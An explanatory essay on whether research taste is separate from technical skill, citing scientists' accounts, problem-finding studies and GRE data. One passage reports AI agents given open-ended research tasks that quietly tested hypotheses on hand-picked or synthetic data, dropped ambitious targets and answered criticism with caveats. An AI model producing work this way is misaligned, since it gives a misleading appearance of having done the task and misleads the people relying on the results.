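# Is research taste separate from technical skill, and can it be assessed?

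## What is research taste, and what would it mean for it to be separate?

Research taste is the judgement behind the open-ended decisions in research: what to work on, what to try and what to conclude. Researchers usually contrast it with technical skill, the ability to do the work correctly. For example, two doctoral students in machine learning might write equally good code and be equally careful with statistics. One spends three years refining a method that the field then drops, while the other picks a question whose answer dozens of groups turn out to need. Colleagues would tend to credit the second student with better taste, although luck could explain the difference just as well.

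Whether taste is separate from technical skill matters to anyone who has to back a researcher before the results are in. An employer can test coding in an afternoon. That test is enough if taste comes with technical skill, but otherwise it will pass people who execute superbly on the wrong problem. Funders reading proposals face the same uncertainty, as do doctoral programmes that teach methods in the hope that judgement will follow. MATS Research's *Any recommendation to the juniors on where/how to gain career capital* summarises 23 interviews that John Teichman conducted in late 2025 with hiring managers, research leads and funders in AI safety. It calls taste perhaps the most "essential and elusive skill" to cultivate. Some organisations found a three-month fellowship too short to tell an independent researcher from one who executes well under close supervision. These are impressions from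 conversations, so they show what employers believe about taste but not whether they can recognise it.

The same uncertainty now affects what people hand over to AI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes agents that carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. Kanke's *rTaste* (2026) cites a risk assessment that found no sign that any of four leading AI laboratories relied on agents to set research agendas. Agents may soon take over these choices if making them well follows from technical ability; otherwise, choosing what to work on could become the slowest step in research.

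### Broad and narrow definitions

Chris Olah, who studies the inner workings of neural networks, defines taste narrowly in his rough note *Research Taste Exercises* (2021), as roughly the ability to choose good problems. Neel Nanda, who works in the same area, uses the word for the intuitions and judgement behind every project decision that has no obvious way to the right answer. These decisions include choosing the problem, deciding which odd result to pursue, predicting which experiments will settle something and which will be inconclusive, and identifying the central claim in messy findings.

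Nanda prefers the broad definition because good judgement seems to be a fairly general skill, so getting better at one part often helps with the rest. If this empirical claim is true, a test of how well someone designs experiments also gives some evidence of how well they would choose a research programme. Otherwise, the broad definition groups several distinct abilities under one name.

It helps to distinguish strategic taste, the ability to choose problems and directions, from tactical taste, the ability to design experiments and interpret results once the problem is fixed. They differ most in how quickly researchers get feedback. It can take only hours or days to discover that an experiment was badly designed, but testing a research idea often takes months, and Olah estimates that a researcher gets only a few pieces of such feedback a year. This slow feedback makes strategic taste hard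 to learn and to measure.

Technical skill covers proving, coding, building, measuring and analysing correctly, but some tasks also require tactical taste. OpenAI uses a scheme from the research group Epoch AI to sort its agents' work into six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. Deciding is mostly strategic taste, and building and running are mostly technical skill. Analysis takes skill to compute a confidence interval correctly and taste to see that the result is too weak to justify another month on the hypothesis.

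Research taste and technical skill also both depend on knowledge of the field. Olah calls theoretical knowledge "table stakes" for taste, and Nanda counts deep knowledge of the field among its ingredients. The dispute is about whether more technical skill still improves the choices of people who already know enough.

Some recent papers on AI use "taste" in another sense, closer to a person's taste in music. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) compares the spread of ideas that language models produce with the spread in human papers. A difference between the two is a difference in preference, and does not by itself mean that either side's choices are worse.

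### Three meanings of "separable"

People who say that taste is separate from skill may mean any of three things. Conceptual separability means that we can describe the two separately and tell which was missing in a given failure. Statistical separability means that people high in one are not reliably high in the other. Functional separability means that one agent can make the choices and another can carry them out, without much loss.

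In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) illustrate the conceptual sense well. They took the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers and gave each to an AI agent with six days and thousands of dollars of computing. The papers' own authors then graded the results as they would a conference submission, and clearly rejected both. The agents did all the engineering without human help. But they tested their hypotheses on small, hand-picked or synthetic datasets, gave up their most ambitious targets within the first ten hours, and responded to criticism by adding caveats when they needed to change the design. The study is weak evidence of what AI can do now, because it covered only two cases, the graders knew that an AI had written the work, and Anthropic has since superseded the model. It does show that an observer can recognise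 both competent execution and poor judgement in the same failed project. Some of the agents' other lapses, such as ignoring the page limit, were failures of neither execution nor judgement.

An invented example shows that taste and technical skill can be separable in some of the three senses but not others. In one chemistry institute, everybody who is good at bench work is also good at choosing reactions to study, because both abilities grow with years of practice. The two abilities are still conceptually separable, since a visitor can describe choosing a reaction and purifying a product as different activities. They are not statistically separable, since looking at someone's purified samples is enough to predict how well they choose. They may still be functionally separable, if the director can write instructions for a technician in another building to follow and the work is just as good.

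In the institute next door, people who are very good at either choosing what to study or working at the bench are often poor at the other, so statistical separability holds. But the work depends on noticing unexpected colours or smells that nobody thought to mention in the instructions. When the director hands the bench work to a technician, the only person who would have known what to do with those clues never learns of them, so functional separability fails.

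Different decisions therefore need different evidence. An employer wondering whether a coding test is enough needs to know whether taste and technical skill are statistically separable. A laboratory that wants to delegate needs to know whether they are functionally separable. Tests such as the one in *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), where one AI system designs the experiments and another runs them, assume that they are. Conceptual separability doesn't answer either question, though neither could be asked without it.

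Skill and taste can be statistically separate to different degrees, usually measured by correlation, a number between −1 and 1 that describes how closely two quantities rise and fall together. Its square is the share of the variation in one that a straight-line prediction from the other accounts for. That share is 9 per cent at a correlation of 0.3 and 81 per cent at 0.9, where people hired for their skill would usually have good taste too.

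The figure also depends on who is in the sample. Suppose a laboratory hires anyone who is outstanding at either coding or choosing what to work on. Its weaker coders will all be excellent at choosing, because they would not have been hired otherwise. The two abilities will then look negatively correlated within the laboratory, even if they are positively correlated among applicants. This is a selection effect, a distortion caused by looking only at people who passed a filter.

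### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how far repeated or independent judgements of the same thing agree. NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, tested this in peer review in 2014 and 2021 by sending a set of papers to two separate committees each year. According to Kirgis and colleagues' summary, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of decisions to accept or reject, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Both committees rejected most submissions, so their overall agreement was higher than their agreement on the papers near the top.

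Low reliability has an awkward consequence for the question of separateness. Random error in a measurement pulls correlations towards zero. In the standard formula of test theory, which assumes that the errors in the two measures are unrelated,

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first measure × reliability of the second)

where reliability runs from 0, pure noise, to 1, perfect consistency. Suppose that skill and taste really correlate at 0.8, that the skill test has a reliability of 0.8, and that the ratings of taste manage only 0.4. The study will then find a correlation of about 0.45. Its readers could conclude that taste is largely a separate ability, when much of the apparent gap came from the noise in the ratings. Any report of a weak link between the two needs checking against this possibility first.

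Validity is how well a measure tracks what it is meant to measure. In *Measuring what matters*, Bean, Hafner and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading AI conferences and judged that very few assess capabilities rigorously. About half of the papers gave no clear definition of what they intended to measure, according to Transformer's account of the review, *When high scores don’t mean high intelligence*. A measure of research taste could easily have the same problem, because the term has at least two definitions.

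High reliability does not guarantee validity, because judges can agree and still be wrong. Researchers who trained in the same few groups, read the same papers and admire the same results will rate proposals alike and share the same blind spots. Olah similarly warns that collaborators and advisers heavily influence a researcher's taste. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) scores AI models on whether they prefer the same AI safety proposals as experienced researchers do. It uses agreement as the standard because there are no outcomes to check the proposals against. That is defensible, but a model with a perfect score would have reproduced the researchers' mistakes as well as their insights.

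Where outcomes do exist, expert opinion has not predicted them especially well. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to carry out ideas in language processing that experts had already scored as proposals. Other experts then scored the finished projects without knowing whether a person or a language model had supplied the idea. In most cases, the two sets of scores correlated only weakly. The later scores were also opinions, and some of the mismatch must come from reviewers who would have disagreed anyway. Still, the reviewers of the finished work had experimental results, and these often did not match the promise of the original idea.

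### Luck, execution and the path not taken

Researchers' choices are hard to judge by how they turn out, because a good choice can fail. If one researcher picks projects with a 30 per cent chance of success and another picks projects with a 20 per cent chance, the weaker chooser will have at least as many successes after ten projects each about 40 per cent of the time. Ten projects take several years at a few a year, and many researchers take on fewer large projects than that in a decade, yet ten outcomes are still too few to rank the two reliably.

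Bad execution can also make a good idea fail, and an outsider who sees only the failure cannot tell whether the idea or the execution was at fault. To address this, Si and colleagues randomly assigned each participant an idea from within their preferred topics, so nobody could keep the best ideas. Participants could alter experimental details but could not substantially change the proposed method. They spent 103 hours on average, and reviewers also rated how faithfully each project followed its idea and how good the code was. Those ratings were nearly equal for ideas from people and ideas from a language model, so sloppy work is unlikely to explain the contrast between the two sources. An individual idea could still have gone to someone poorly suited to carry it out.

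The hardest obstacle is that a choice is good or bad by comparison with its alternatives, and a researcher who pursues one option normally leaves the others unexplored. Success stories therefore prove little. In Olah's note, the researcher Christian Szegedy recalls that most of his best work began as ideas that everybody called useless or uninteresting. Olah saw a lot of truth in this but warned of survivorship bias, because people who ignored the same criticism and got nowhere are seldom quoted. The same problem applies to whole fields. *IdeaTaste* (2026), which tests whether AI agents anticipate the research that a community goes on to do, acknowledges that a proposal matching nothing in the later literature might have been a valuable direction that no one pursued.

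When experiments are small, researchers can avoid this problem by running all of them. Kanke had AI models propose five small experiments based on a recent paper, forecast the results, and rank them by how worthwhile they were to pursue. A separate AI system then attempted all five, so each first choice could be compared with the alternatives. Other AI models judged how valuable the results were, so the measure still depends partly on opinion. The method is practical because each experiment was limited to 45 minutes on a single graphics processor. A doctoral student choosing among five thesis topics will usually pursue only one, which leaves no comparable record for the other four.

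## What do accomplished researchers say about it?

Accomplished researchers can explain why they passed over certain projects, though they can't know how those projects would have turned out. Scientists have published such accounts for more than a century, mostly as advice to students. Nearly all think that choosing projects well matters a great deal, but they disagree about where the ability comes from. Some describe it as a gift or habit that very able people can lack, while others think it develops through years of technical work and cannot exist without it.

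### Able people who chose badly

In his 1986 talk *You and Your Research*, the mathematician Richard Hamming asked why so few scientists make significant contributions. He had spent thirty years at Bell Labs, AT&T's research arm, and said that quite a few people in its mathematics department were far more able than he was but produced less. He thought that the average scientist spends almost all their time on problems they do not expect to be important. He also noticed that colleagues who kept their office doors closed got more done at first, but ten years later were working hard on slightly the wrong things. Those who kept their doors open were interrupted, but they also picked up clues about what mattered. Hamming admitted that he could not prove which caused which.

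If Hamming was right about his colleagues, taste and technical skill are statistically separable, at least among people good enough for Bell Labs to hire, although hiring itself could have produced some of that pattern. But when he explained why some abler colleagues produced less, he first cited a lack of drive and commitment, and poor choice of problems was only part of his answer.

One of Hamming's best-known stories is weaker evidence than it looks that choosing important problems leads to success. Hamming used to ask the chemists at lunch what the important problems in their field were, then later which important problems they were working on, and eventually why they were at Bell Labs if their work was not important. One chemist, Dave McCall, thought about the question all summer. He soon became head of his department and later joined the National Academy of Engineering, while Hamming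 never heard of the others again. But McCall also told Hamming that he had not changed his research, so a different choice of problem did not set him apart from the other chemists at that point.

Hamming's account of his own work on differential equations separates judgement from execution more clearly. He was using an early digital computer on a military problem that the best analog machines could not handle, and a crude method was giving him the answer. Then he realised that every analog laboratory would search his report for flaws, and that his real task was to show beyond question that a digital machine could beat theirs. He reworked the method and gave it an elegant theory. The numerical results were the same, but the new method carried his name for years. Building the theory took mathematical skill, but he also needed judgement to see that the job required a theory even though the crude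 method already gave the right answers.

The idea and the mathematics can also come from different people. Hamming recalled Bill Pfann, who invented zone melting, a way of purifying solids. Pfann came to him with a vague idea and some equations but, as far as Hamming could tell, didn't know much mathematics. Hamming worked on the problem a little and taught him to run the computers, and Pfann eventually collected all the prizes in his field. Pfann must have had plenty of other technical skills, so the story shows only that he could get help with one he lacked.

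John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, tells new machine learning researchers in *An Opinionated Guide to ML Research* (2020) that choosing the right problems matters even more than "raw technical skill". He thinks that when exceptionally smart and hard-working people fail to do great research, the main reason is that they work on unimportant problems.

In a passage that Today in Science History reproduces, the biologist Peter Medawar compared James Watson, who helped to discover the structure of DNA, with more than twenty graduates of similar ability whom English universities produced in the 1950s. Medawar thought Watson's advantage was that he had "something important to be clever about". This could mean that Watson had better taste than the others, or that he was lucky enough to be near the right problem.

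W. I. B. Beveridge, an animal pathologist at Cambridge, devoted a section of *The Art of Scientific Investigation* (1950) to "scientific taste". He compared it to a sense of beauty, in that a person feels that a line of work is worth following, perhaps without knowing why. He used the word broadly, as Nanda does now, to cover choosing a subject, recognising a promising clue, dropping a hypothesis that needs too many modifications, and forming an opinion of a discovery before the evidence is decisive. He thought people start with different amounts of taste but can cultivate it.

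Beveridge also believed that taste shows early. He thought a talented student usually has no trouble finding a problem, and that it was a bad sign if someone had finished their studies without noticing any gaps or inconsistencies in the subject. A laboratory could easily use this as a test, but he offered no record of how such students turned out. A researcher with poor taste may feel just as sure as one with good taste, and Beveridge warned that only results can show how reliable a person's feelings are.

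### Taste that grows out of the work

The French mathematician Henri Poincaré considered choice central to technical thinking. In *L'Invention Mathématique* (1908), he wrote that anyone can combine known mathematical objects in new ways, but almost all of the combinations are worthless, and creating means making the few useful ones. He then corrected his use of "choice" in a passage that The Marginalian (2012) reprints. The word suggests a customer looking through samples, he wrote, but there are too many combinations to look through in a lifetime, and the useless ones never even occur to the inventor.

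A small advantage in this kind of selection can make a large difference to results. Suppose a proof takes five steps, and two mathematicians carry out every step perfectly once they have thought of it. One picks the right next step 90 per cent of the time and the other 70 per cent. The first will pick all five steps correctly 59 per cent of the time, and the second 17 per cent.

Poincaré believed that much of the selection happens unconsciously, but only after a period of deliberate effort. Even if that effort seems to have failed, the "unconscious machine" would have produced nothing without it, he wrote in a passage quoted by The Marginalian (2013). He also thought that people differ in intuition, and that some can understand and apply mathematics without being able to create it. If he was right, mathematicians would lose something by handing all their calculations to somebody else, because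 doing the calculations prepares them to choose.

In *Problem Solving* (1957), Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, wrote that recognising a problem that is both soluble and worth solving is "a discovery in its own right". *The Logic of Tacit Inference* (1966) argues that no rules can account for how a scientist finds a good idea for starting an inquiry. Polanyi compared this ability to trained perception. Medical students struggle for weeks before they can see the true shapes in an X-ray of a lung, and afterwards they cannot put into words what they have learned to see. Polanyi called this tacit knowledge. Cyclists also have it. They keep their balance by steering into curves whose radius depends on their speed and angle of tilt, but memorising the formula would not stop a beginner from falling off.

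If taste is tacit in this way, researchers acquire it by practising in a field and cannot teach all of it through instructions. That would limit functional separability, as in the second of the two invented chemistry institutes.

Polanyi also used a paradox from Plato's *Meno* to argue that tacit knowledge must exist, in a passage from his book *The Tacit Dimension* quoted on the web page *more Meno*. The paradox is that if you know what you are looking for, you have no problem to solve, and if you do not know, you cannot expect to find it. Yet people do find solutions, so Polanyi concluded that they must know things they cannot tell.

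*Polanyi on the Meno Paradox*, a reply published online by Cambridge University Press in 2022, argues that the paradox can be answered without tacit knowledge. One possible answer is that people can know how to check a solution before they have one. For example, someone factorising 8,633 does not know the factors in advance, but can confirm that 89 times 97 is 8,633. This answer works less well for choosing a problem than for solving one that comes with a test, because nobody has a quick check for whether an open question deserves five years of work. Even so, a researcher who cannot explain a choice may not have tried hard enough to put the reasons into words.

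Outsiders' discoveries are hard to explain if taste requires long training in the field. Beveridge mentions J. H. W. Mules, a sheepman with no scientific training, who found a way to prevent blowfly attacks on sheep after many scientists had failed. Louis Pasteur made his most brilliant discoveries outside the branch of science he had trained in. Beveridge's explanation was that successful outsiders usually bring knowledge from elsewhere. He thought that experts have the advantage while knowledge in a field is still growing, but that their established ways of thinking hinder them once it stops growing.

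How much technical knowledge a researcher needs to choose problems well may also depend on the subject. In his essay *The Two Cultures of Mathematics* (2000), the mathematician Timothy Gowers distinguished people whose main aim is to solve problems from those who care more about building and understanding theories, and he linked this to the different aptitudes that branches of mathematics require. A newcomer to graph theory, the study of networks of points and lines, can understand the basic objects almost at once. Progress in algebraic number theory often comes from combining many existing results, so a newcomer has to learn a great deal before they can tell which questions are promising. Two excellent mathematicians may therefore disagree about what is worth doing without either having poor taste.

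### Worth and feasibility

Medawar called research "the art of the soluble". According to a reader's LibraryThing review of *The Art of the Soluble*, he was answering the writer Arthur Koestler, who had complained that scientists avoid the big, hard questions. Medawar replied that nobody admires a scientist for failing at a problem beyond their competence, and that good scientists study the most important problems they think they can solve.

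Hamming also considered a problem important only if there was a reasonable way to attack it. He excluded time travel, teleportation and antigravity for this reason, though achieving any of them would bring a Nobel Prize and any amount of money. He thought great scientists keep 10 to 20 important problems in mind while they wait for an idea that bears on one of them, then drop everything else when it comes. Choosing these problems is partly a matter of taste, but recognizing that a new technique has made one of them solvable takes technical knowledge.

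In *How To Choose a Good Scientific Problem* (2009), Uri Alon, a biologist at the Weizmann Institute in Israel, plots possible projects on a chart by feasibility, for example how long each will probably take, and by interest, meaning how much knowledge each should add. If one project beats another on both, the researcher can cross out the worse one. Economists and engineers call the remaining projects the Pareto front.

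For example, suppose project A takes one year and scores 4 out of 10 for interest, B takes two years and scores 3, and C takes four years and scores 9. B can be ruled out because A is both quicker and more interesting. The chart doesn't show whether A or C is the better choice. Alon would recommend something like A to a new doctoral student, who needs an early success. Someone starting a laboratory has ten years to fill, and might prefer a larger version of C that they can divide into smaller projects.

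Feasibility in this scheme depends on the researchers' skills and the laboratory's technology. If another laboratory can finish B in six months, B goes back on the front. Polanyi likewise wrote that investigators must weigh their own ability, and that of their collaborators, against the expected difficulty. So the same choice can be sensible for one person and foolish for another, and nobody can assess it without knowing what the chooser can do. Greater technical skill also makes more good projects feasible. Highly skilled people may therefore seem to have better taste than they do, because fewer of their choices can go badly wrong.

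These writers agree less about what makes a problem worthwhile. Alon thinks that interest is personal, and suggests asking which problem you would work on if you were the only person on earth. Medawar, by contrast, argued that almost any problem becomes interesting if you study it deeply enough, so scientists should look for problems whose answers matter to humankind, as Farnam Street recounts. Schulman asks whether a project could bring a tenfold improvement or only a 10 per cent one. An outside panel could at least try to apply Medawar's or Schulman's standard, but on Alon's view it could not say how interesting a problem should be to someone else.

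Feasibility is also hard to judge. Max Perutz needed 22 years to solve the structure of haemoglobin, he recalled in *True Science* (London Review of Books). A colleague applying Medawar's rule in the fifteenth year might reasonably have told him to stop. Researchers can also know the criteria and still not find a problem that meets them. When the website Edge asked scientists what questions they were asking themselves, the evolutionary biologist George C. Williams replied that he could not think of one worth sending (*What Questions Are You Asking Yourself?*, 1998). He wished for one of great interest that somebody had some hope of solving.

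### Why Schulman stayed with an unfashionable method

Schulman describes his doctoral research in enough detail to separate what he knew from what he judged. He wanted a simulated three-dimensional robot to learn to run from scratch by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts its behaviour according to the rewards it receives. He settled on policy gradient methods, which directly adjust the program's rule for choosing actions so that well-rewarded actions become more likely. The main alternative was Q-learning, which estimates how much reward each action will eventually bring and takes the one with the highest estimate.

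While Schulman was getting his first results, the company DeepMind showed that a form of Q-learning could play Atari video games. Many researchers switched to improving that method. Schulman stayed with policy gradients, reached his goal, and developed the algorithms that became his best-known work, including PPO.

His main reason for not following the others was technical. He had already explored Q-learning and concluded that it was a poor approach for locomotion. He does not explain why, but one well-known difficulty is that basic Q-learning has to compare all available actions. An Atari controller allows at most 18, while a body with ten joints, each able to push at five strengths, has nearly ten million combinations. Researchers have since found ways around this, so his conclusion applied to the methods of the time.

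Choosing the goal was much more a matter of judgement. Schulman chose running because it was concrete and the result would excite him. He kept knowledge about running out of the algorithm because he wanted a method that would work on other problems. He could learn from his tests that Q-learning did not suit running, but not whether running was still worth pursuing when so much attention had moved to Atari. Another researcher with the same results might sensibly have changed goals. Someone just as attached to running who had never tried Q-learning would have had little reason to resist the fashion.

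His choice of policy gradients drew on both. They seemed the easiest methods to analyse mathematically, and he could use his strength in optimisation, the mathematics of finding the best settings. He had already done influential work on optimisation while trying to get a robot to tie knots, a project whose overall goal came from his adviser. Policy gradients might have been a poor choice for someone without that skill.

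PPO later became a standard way to train language models on human feedback, which makes Schulman's decision to work on running robots look even better than it could have at the time. He deserves credit for insisting on a general method, but not for foreseeing this use, which had nothing to do with his reasons for choosing the robots.

### How far to trust successful people

Olah's warning about survivorship bias applies to all of these writers. Some researchers who failed may also have kept a list of important problems, left their doors open and resisted fashion. Without knowing how many did, nobody can say whether these habits make success more likely. In his talk, Hamming called his own evidence on one question "a biased sample", because he had asked people who had done great work whether the effort was worth it but had never dared to ask those who had not.

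Unlike most of the others, Hamming compared successful colleagues with less successful ones, but he did so informally and already knew how their careers had gone. He also admitted a mistake that suggests caution about such impressions. He thought so little of a colleague named Clogston that he would have fired him. Another manager kept Clogston, who invented a new type of cable and then produced a steady stream of good ideas.

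Hamming argued that researchers like Albert Einstein and Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, did too many good things for luck to explain their careers. Repeated success is evidence against pure luck. But it could come from technical skill, drive or better opportunities as well as from taste, and Hamming himself compared knowledge and productivity to compound interest.

He also remarked that scientists often did less impressive work after winning early recognition or moving to the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. He blamed fame and overly comfortable working conditions. But chance alone would produce some decline, because people who win recognition for exceptional work have usually had good luck as well as ability, and their luck will on average be more ordinary the next time.

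Hindsight distorts the stories too. In one that Hamming repeated but could not vouch for, physicists at Berkeley had data that would have revealed nuclear fission but were busy building more equipment instead of analysing it. This sounds like terrible judgement only because we know what was in the data. Published papers do little to correct such memories. Beveridge noted that scientists present their results in a logical order that seldom matches how they reached them, so the papers leave out most of the choices they made.

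Some of these writers also draw on others, so when they agree, they may be repeating advice they all admired instead of reaching the same view independently. Polanyi's stages of discovery go back to Poincaré, whom Beveridge also quotes. Schulman recommends Hamming's talk, and Jason Wei's *Practicing AI research* recommends both Hamming and Schulman.

Accomplished researchers' accounts are more useful for identifying the decisions researchers face than for learning how to make them. Alon and Schulman, for example, both discuss what to do when a project is going badly and another idea starts to look better. Alon encourages researchers to switch if the new direction is more interesting and more feasible. Schulman warns that people give up promising ideas too often, and that the first results of the new idea will usually disappoint too. Both accounts support including this decision in a test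 of research taste, but because their advice conflicts, scoring the answers would require other evidence.

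## Are good problem finders and good problem solvers the same people?

Psychologists have tried to get past conflicting advice by watching people choose what to work on and then judging what they produce. Problem finding is their term for discovering and formulating a problem, as opposed to solving one that somebody else has set. Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi and Jacob Getzels began the best-known study at the University of Chicago in the 1960s. They chose artists because an observer can follow a drawing from the blank sheet to the finished work but can't see most of the choices a scientist makes.

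### Thirty-one students and a still life

*The Systems Model of Creativity* (Csikszentmihalyi, 2014) reprints the 1971 paper on the experiment. Thirty-one male students in the last two years of a leading art school came to a studio one at a time. A table there held 27 objects, including a bunch of grapes, an antique book and a polished gear shift. Each student picked some of them, arranged them on a second table and drew until he felt he had finished.

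An observer watched what each student did before starting to draw. The problem-finding score used three measures: how many objects the student handled, how rarely other students had chosen the ones he used, and how thoroughly he explored them. For exploration, a student scored 1 for only carrying objects across, 2 for examining one by holding it up to his eyes or feeling its weight, 3 for experimenting with it (by looking through the lens, say, or folding the hat into new shapes), and 5 for both examining and experimenting. His final score was 1 plus a point for each measure on which he was above the group's median, so it ran from 1 to 4.

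Five well-known artists and critics rated the drawings from 1 to 9 for originality, craftsmanship and overall aesthetic value, without knowing who had drawn them. The problem-finding score correlated at 0.54 with originality but only 0.28 with craftsmanship, and the latter could easily be chance in such a small group.

The judges' ratings of originality and craftsmanship correlated at 0.76, so the students whose drawings seemed original mostly seemed to draw well too. This weakens the apparent evidence that finding problems is separate from technical skill. Either the two qualities usually go together, or judges find it hard to admire one without admiring the other.

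The judges also disagreed a good deal. Their pooled ratings had a reliability of 0.69 for originality and 0.58 for craftsmanship. Correcting for this noise would raise the two correlations to about 0.65 and 0.37, so the noise does not explain the gap between them. The small sample of 31 students is a bigger problem. The true correlation could plausibly be between 0.23 and 0.75 for originality, and between −0.08 and 0.58 for craftsmanship.

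Part of the link between the score and originality is almost automatic, because a student who picks an object that few others wanted has already made his drawing unlike theirs. The score also rises with wide exploration, whether or not the student then chooses well, and choosing well is what people usually mean by taste. Csikszentmihalyi and Getzels themselves warned against concluding that touching many objects causes originality.

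Later accounts make the result sound clearer than it was. In his introduction to the 2014 book, Csikszentmihalyi recalls that experts preferred the drawings that ended up looking nothing like their first strokes. The closest measure in the 1971 paper is the share of drawing time before the final structure appeared in photographs taken every six minutes. It had almost no correlation with ratings of originality (0.08) or overall value (0.09). Students who changed the arrangement on paper, by moving objects or adding new ones, did get much higher ratings for originality, with a correlation of 0.61. But that measure reflects the finished drawing at least as much as the way the student worked.

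### What became of the students

Getzels and Csikszentmihalyi later followed up on the students and published the results in their book *The Creative Vision* (1976). Sawyer recounts in *The 1960s Art School Experiment That Redefined Creativity* that they traced 27 of the 31 five years after graduation and asked about gallery shows, dealers, sales and museums. They found that the students whose approach had involved the most problem finding had been far more successful. Of the 11 whose approach had involved the least, eight had left art altogether.

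This is better evidence than the judges' ratings because it comes from later events, not from opinions of the same drawing. But people leave art for many reasons, including money, and those who enjoy open-ended exploration may be more willing to live on an artist's income. Freeman (1994) writes in *The Artists Project* that it was already clear that success took much more than problem finding. Sociable people and those who could withstand the pressures of the art world did better.

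Eighteen years after graduation, some of the most promising students were working in real estate or remodelling old houses, and one was a thriving plumbing contractor in New Jersey. The wider study had also included women, who had outscored the men on its creativity tests and impressed their teachers more. None of the women was professionally known as an artist by then, while at least six of the men were becoming established. Csikszentmihalyi concluded that nobody can understand creativity by studying individuals alone, because a community of experts decides whose work counts. Measuring taste by success has the same problem, so the women's careers are poor evidence about their judgement.

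### From art to science

Csikszentmihalyi and Getzels left open whether their result would hold in mathematics or the sciences, and there is good reason to doubt that it would hold unchanged. They noted that an exploratory approach might succeed only in a culture that rewards originality, as the art world of the 1960s did. Scientists value originality too, but a scientific question, unlike a drawing, can be highly original and still have no answer, or an answer that nobody can use.

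The task also covers only a small part of what researchers choose. Someone else had decided that the students would draw a still life, and a student who disliked his arrangement could change it in a minute. The task is closer to designing an experiment than to committing several years to a research programme.

Abdulla's 2016 dissertation, *A Systematic Review and a Meta-Analysis of the Relationship Between Problem Finding*, reports that Rostan compared 80 men who worked in art or science, some of them critically acclaimed and others competent professionals. The acclaimed men spent a larger share of their time finding the problem, which agrees with the art students' results. But these men were already acclaimed when Rostan studied them, so they may have learned from their success that they could take their time.

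Csikszentmihalyi also argued about the distinction with Herbert Simon, a Nobel laureate in economics who studied decision making. Simon had written a program that could rediscover scientific laws, such as the elliptical orbits of the planets, in minutes when given the right information. By Csikszentmihalyi's account, Simon concluded that creativity is just fast problem solving. Csikszentmihalyi replied that the original scientists had to work out which information mattered, whereas Simon gave the program both the information and the method.

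The reply succeeds against Simon's example, which shows only that a machine can solve a problem once a person has found it. It doesn't refute the broader idea that finding a problem is a kind of search, which a person or a program could do well or badly using much the same abilities. Kovar (1983) explains in *The Relationship of Perceptual-Cognitive, Affective and Bio-Social Factors to Artistic Success* that artists in *The Creative Vision*'s model redefine the problem while they solve it, which blurs the line between finding and solving. If scientists do the same, the person at the bench is still making choices about the problem after the project has supposedly been settled.

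### Finding and solving in the same people

The link is weaker in larger samples than it was among the art students. *Problem Finding and Creativity* (Abdulla, Paek and colleagues, 2018) combined 40 studies with 6,649 participants, from children to adults. Problem finding and creativity had an average correlation of 0.22, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.11 to 0.32. A straight-line prediction from one would account for about 5 per cent of the variation in the other.

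The average combines 196 correlations that range from −0.50 to 0.99, according to Abdulla's dissertation, which reports the same analysis in more detail. The 0.99 came from a sample of 2,636 people, and the average drops to 0.20 without it. One study supplied 40 of the 196 correlations. The results also had a lopsided pattern that can occur when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished, although it can have other causes.

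The average was 0.36 for problem finding in writing and 0.20 in art, but only 0.16 in science and mathematics. Studies that measured creativity with problem-solving tasks averaged 0.20, with an interval from 0.02 to 0.37. This is only partial evidence on whether good finders are good solvers, because Abdulla included only solving tasks that call for divergent thinking, which means producing many different ideas. The figure leaves out much of what scientists mean by technical skill, such as proving a theorem or finding the error in a program.

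Cai and Hwang gave mathematics problems to Chinese and American students and found a much stronger link between posing and solving problems in the Chinese group. Kar and colleagues found a positive link among people training to teach mathematics in elementary schools. The difference between the countries suggests that the strength of the link depends partly on what students practise at school, so there may be no single correlation.

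Other tests ask people to solve and find problems with the same material. Smilansky devised one based on Raven's matrices, in which people pick the missing piece of a visual pattern. They complete part of the test and then invent a new item for it. Mumford and colleagues gave a modified version to 250 undergraduates and found that motivation and self-initiation helped explain the quality and originality of the invented items. So even in a test built to isolate problem finding, the differences between people partly reflected how they approached the work, not just their ability.

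The psychologist Patricia Arlin proposed that problem finding is a stage of mental development beyond formal reasoning, so everyone who is good at finding problems can also solve them, but many good solvers cannot find them. Under this theory, an employer could use a technical test to rule people out but not to choose among those who passed. Arlin reported results that fitted the theory, but Cropper and colleagues repeated her study and concluded that problem finding and formal reasoning were unrelated.

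The measures of problem finding may be flawed. Arlin asked 60 women in their final year of college to raise questions about a problematic situation. The quality of their questions correlated weakly and positively with some measures of creative thinking, and the number of questions had almost no correlation with them. Artley and colleagues used the same definitions with 84 undergraduates and found roughly the opposite. The number of questions correlated with creativity at 0.47 and their quality at −0.07. Because the results differed so much between two similar groups, a low correlation between these scores and problem solving is weak evidence that problem finding and problem solving are separate abilities.

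### How far technical tests predict research

Studies of admission tests compare how well people solve problems set by others with what they later achieve as researchers. In 2001 the psychologists Nathan Kuncel, Sarah Hezlett and Deniz Ones combined results for 82,659 American graduate students who had taken the Graduate Record Examinations, or GRE. After correcting for the limited range of scores among admitted students, they found that the tests correlated with graduate grades at between 0.32 and 0.41.

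The tests predicted research much less well. The correlation with how much research students produced was 0.09 for the verbal test, 0.11 for the quantitative test and 0.21 for tests of knowledge in a particular subject. The correlations with how often others cited the work were higher, at 0.17, 0.23 and 0.24. It makes sense that the subject tests did best, since even researchers who disagree about taste tend to agree that it requires knowledge of the field.

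Two later studies of biomedical programmes found no link between test scores and research output. Liane Moneta-Koehler and colleagues followed 683 doctoral students at Vanderbilt University and found that GRE scores helped predict first-semester grades but not how many first-author papers the students published. Joshua Hall, Anna O'Connell and Jeanette Cook studied 280 students at the University of North Carolina and found that neither test scores nor previous grades distinguished the productive ones, but recommenders' ratings did. The recommenders had seen the students work, and could have been responding to taste, persistence, laboratory skill or all three.

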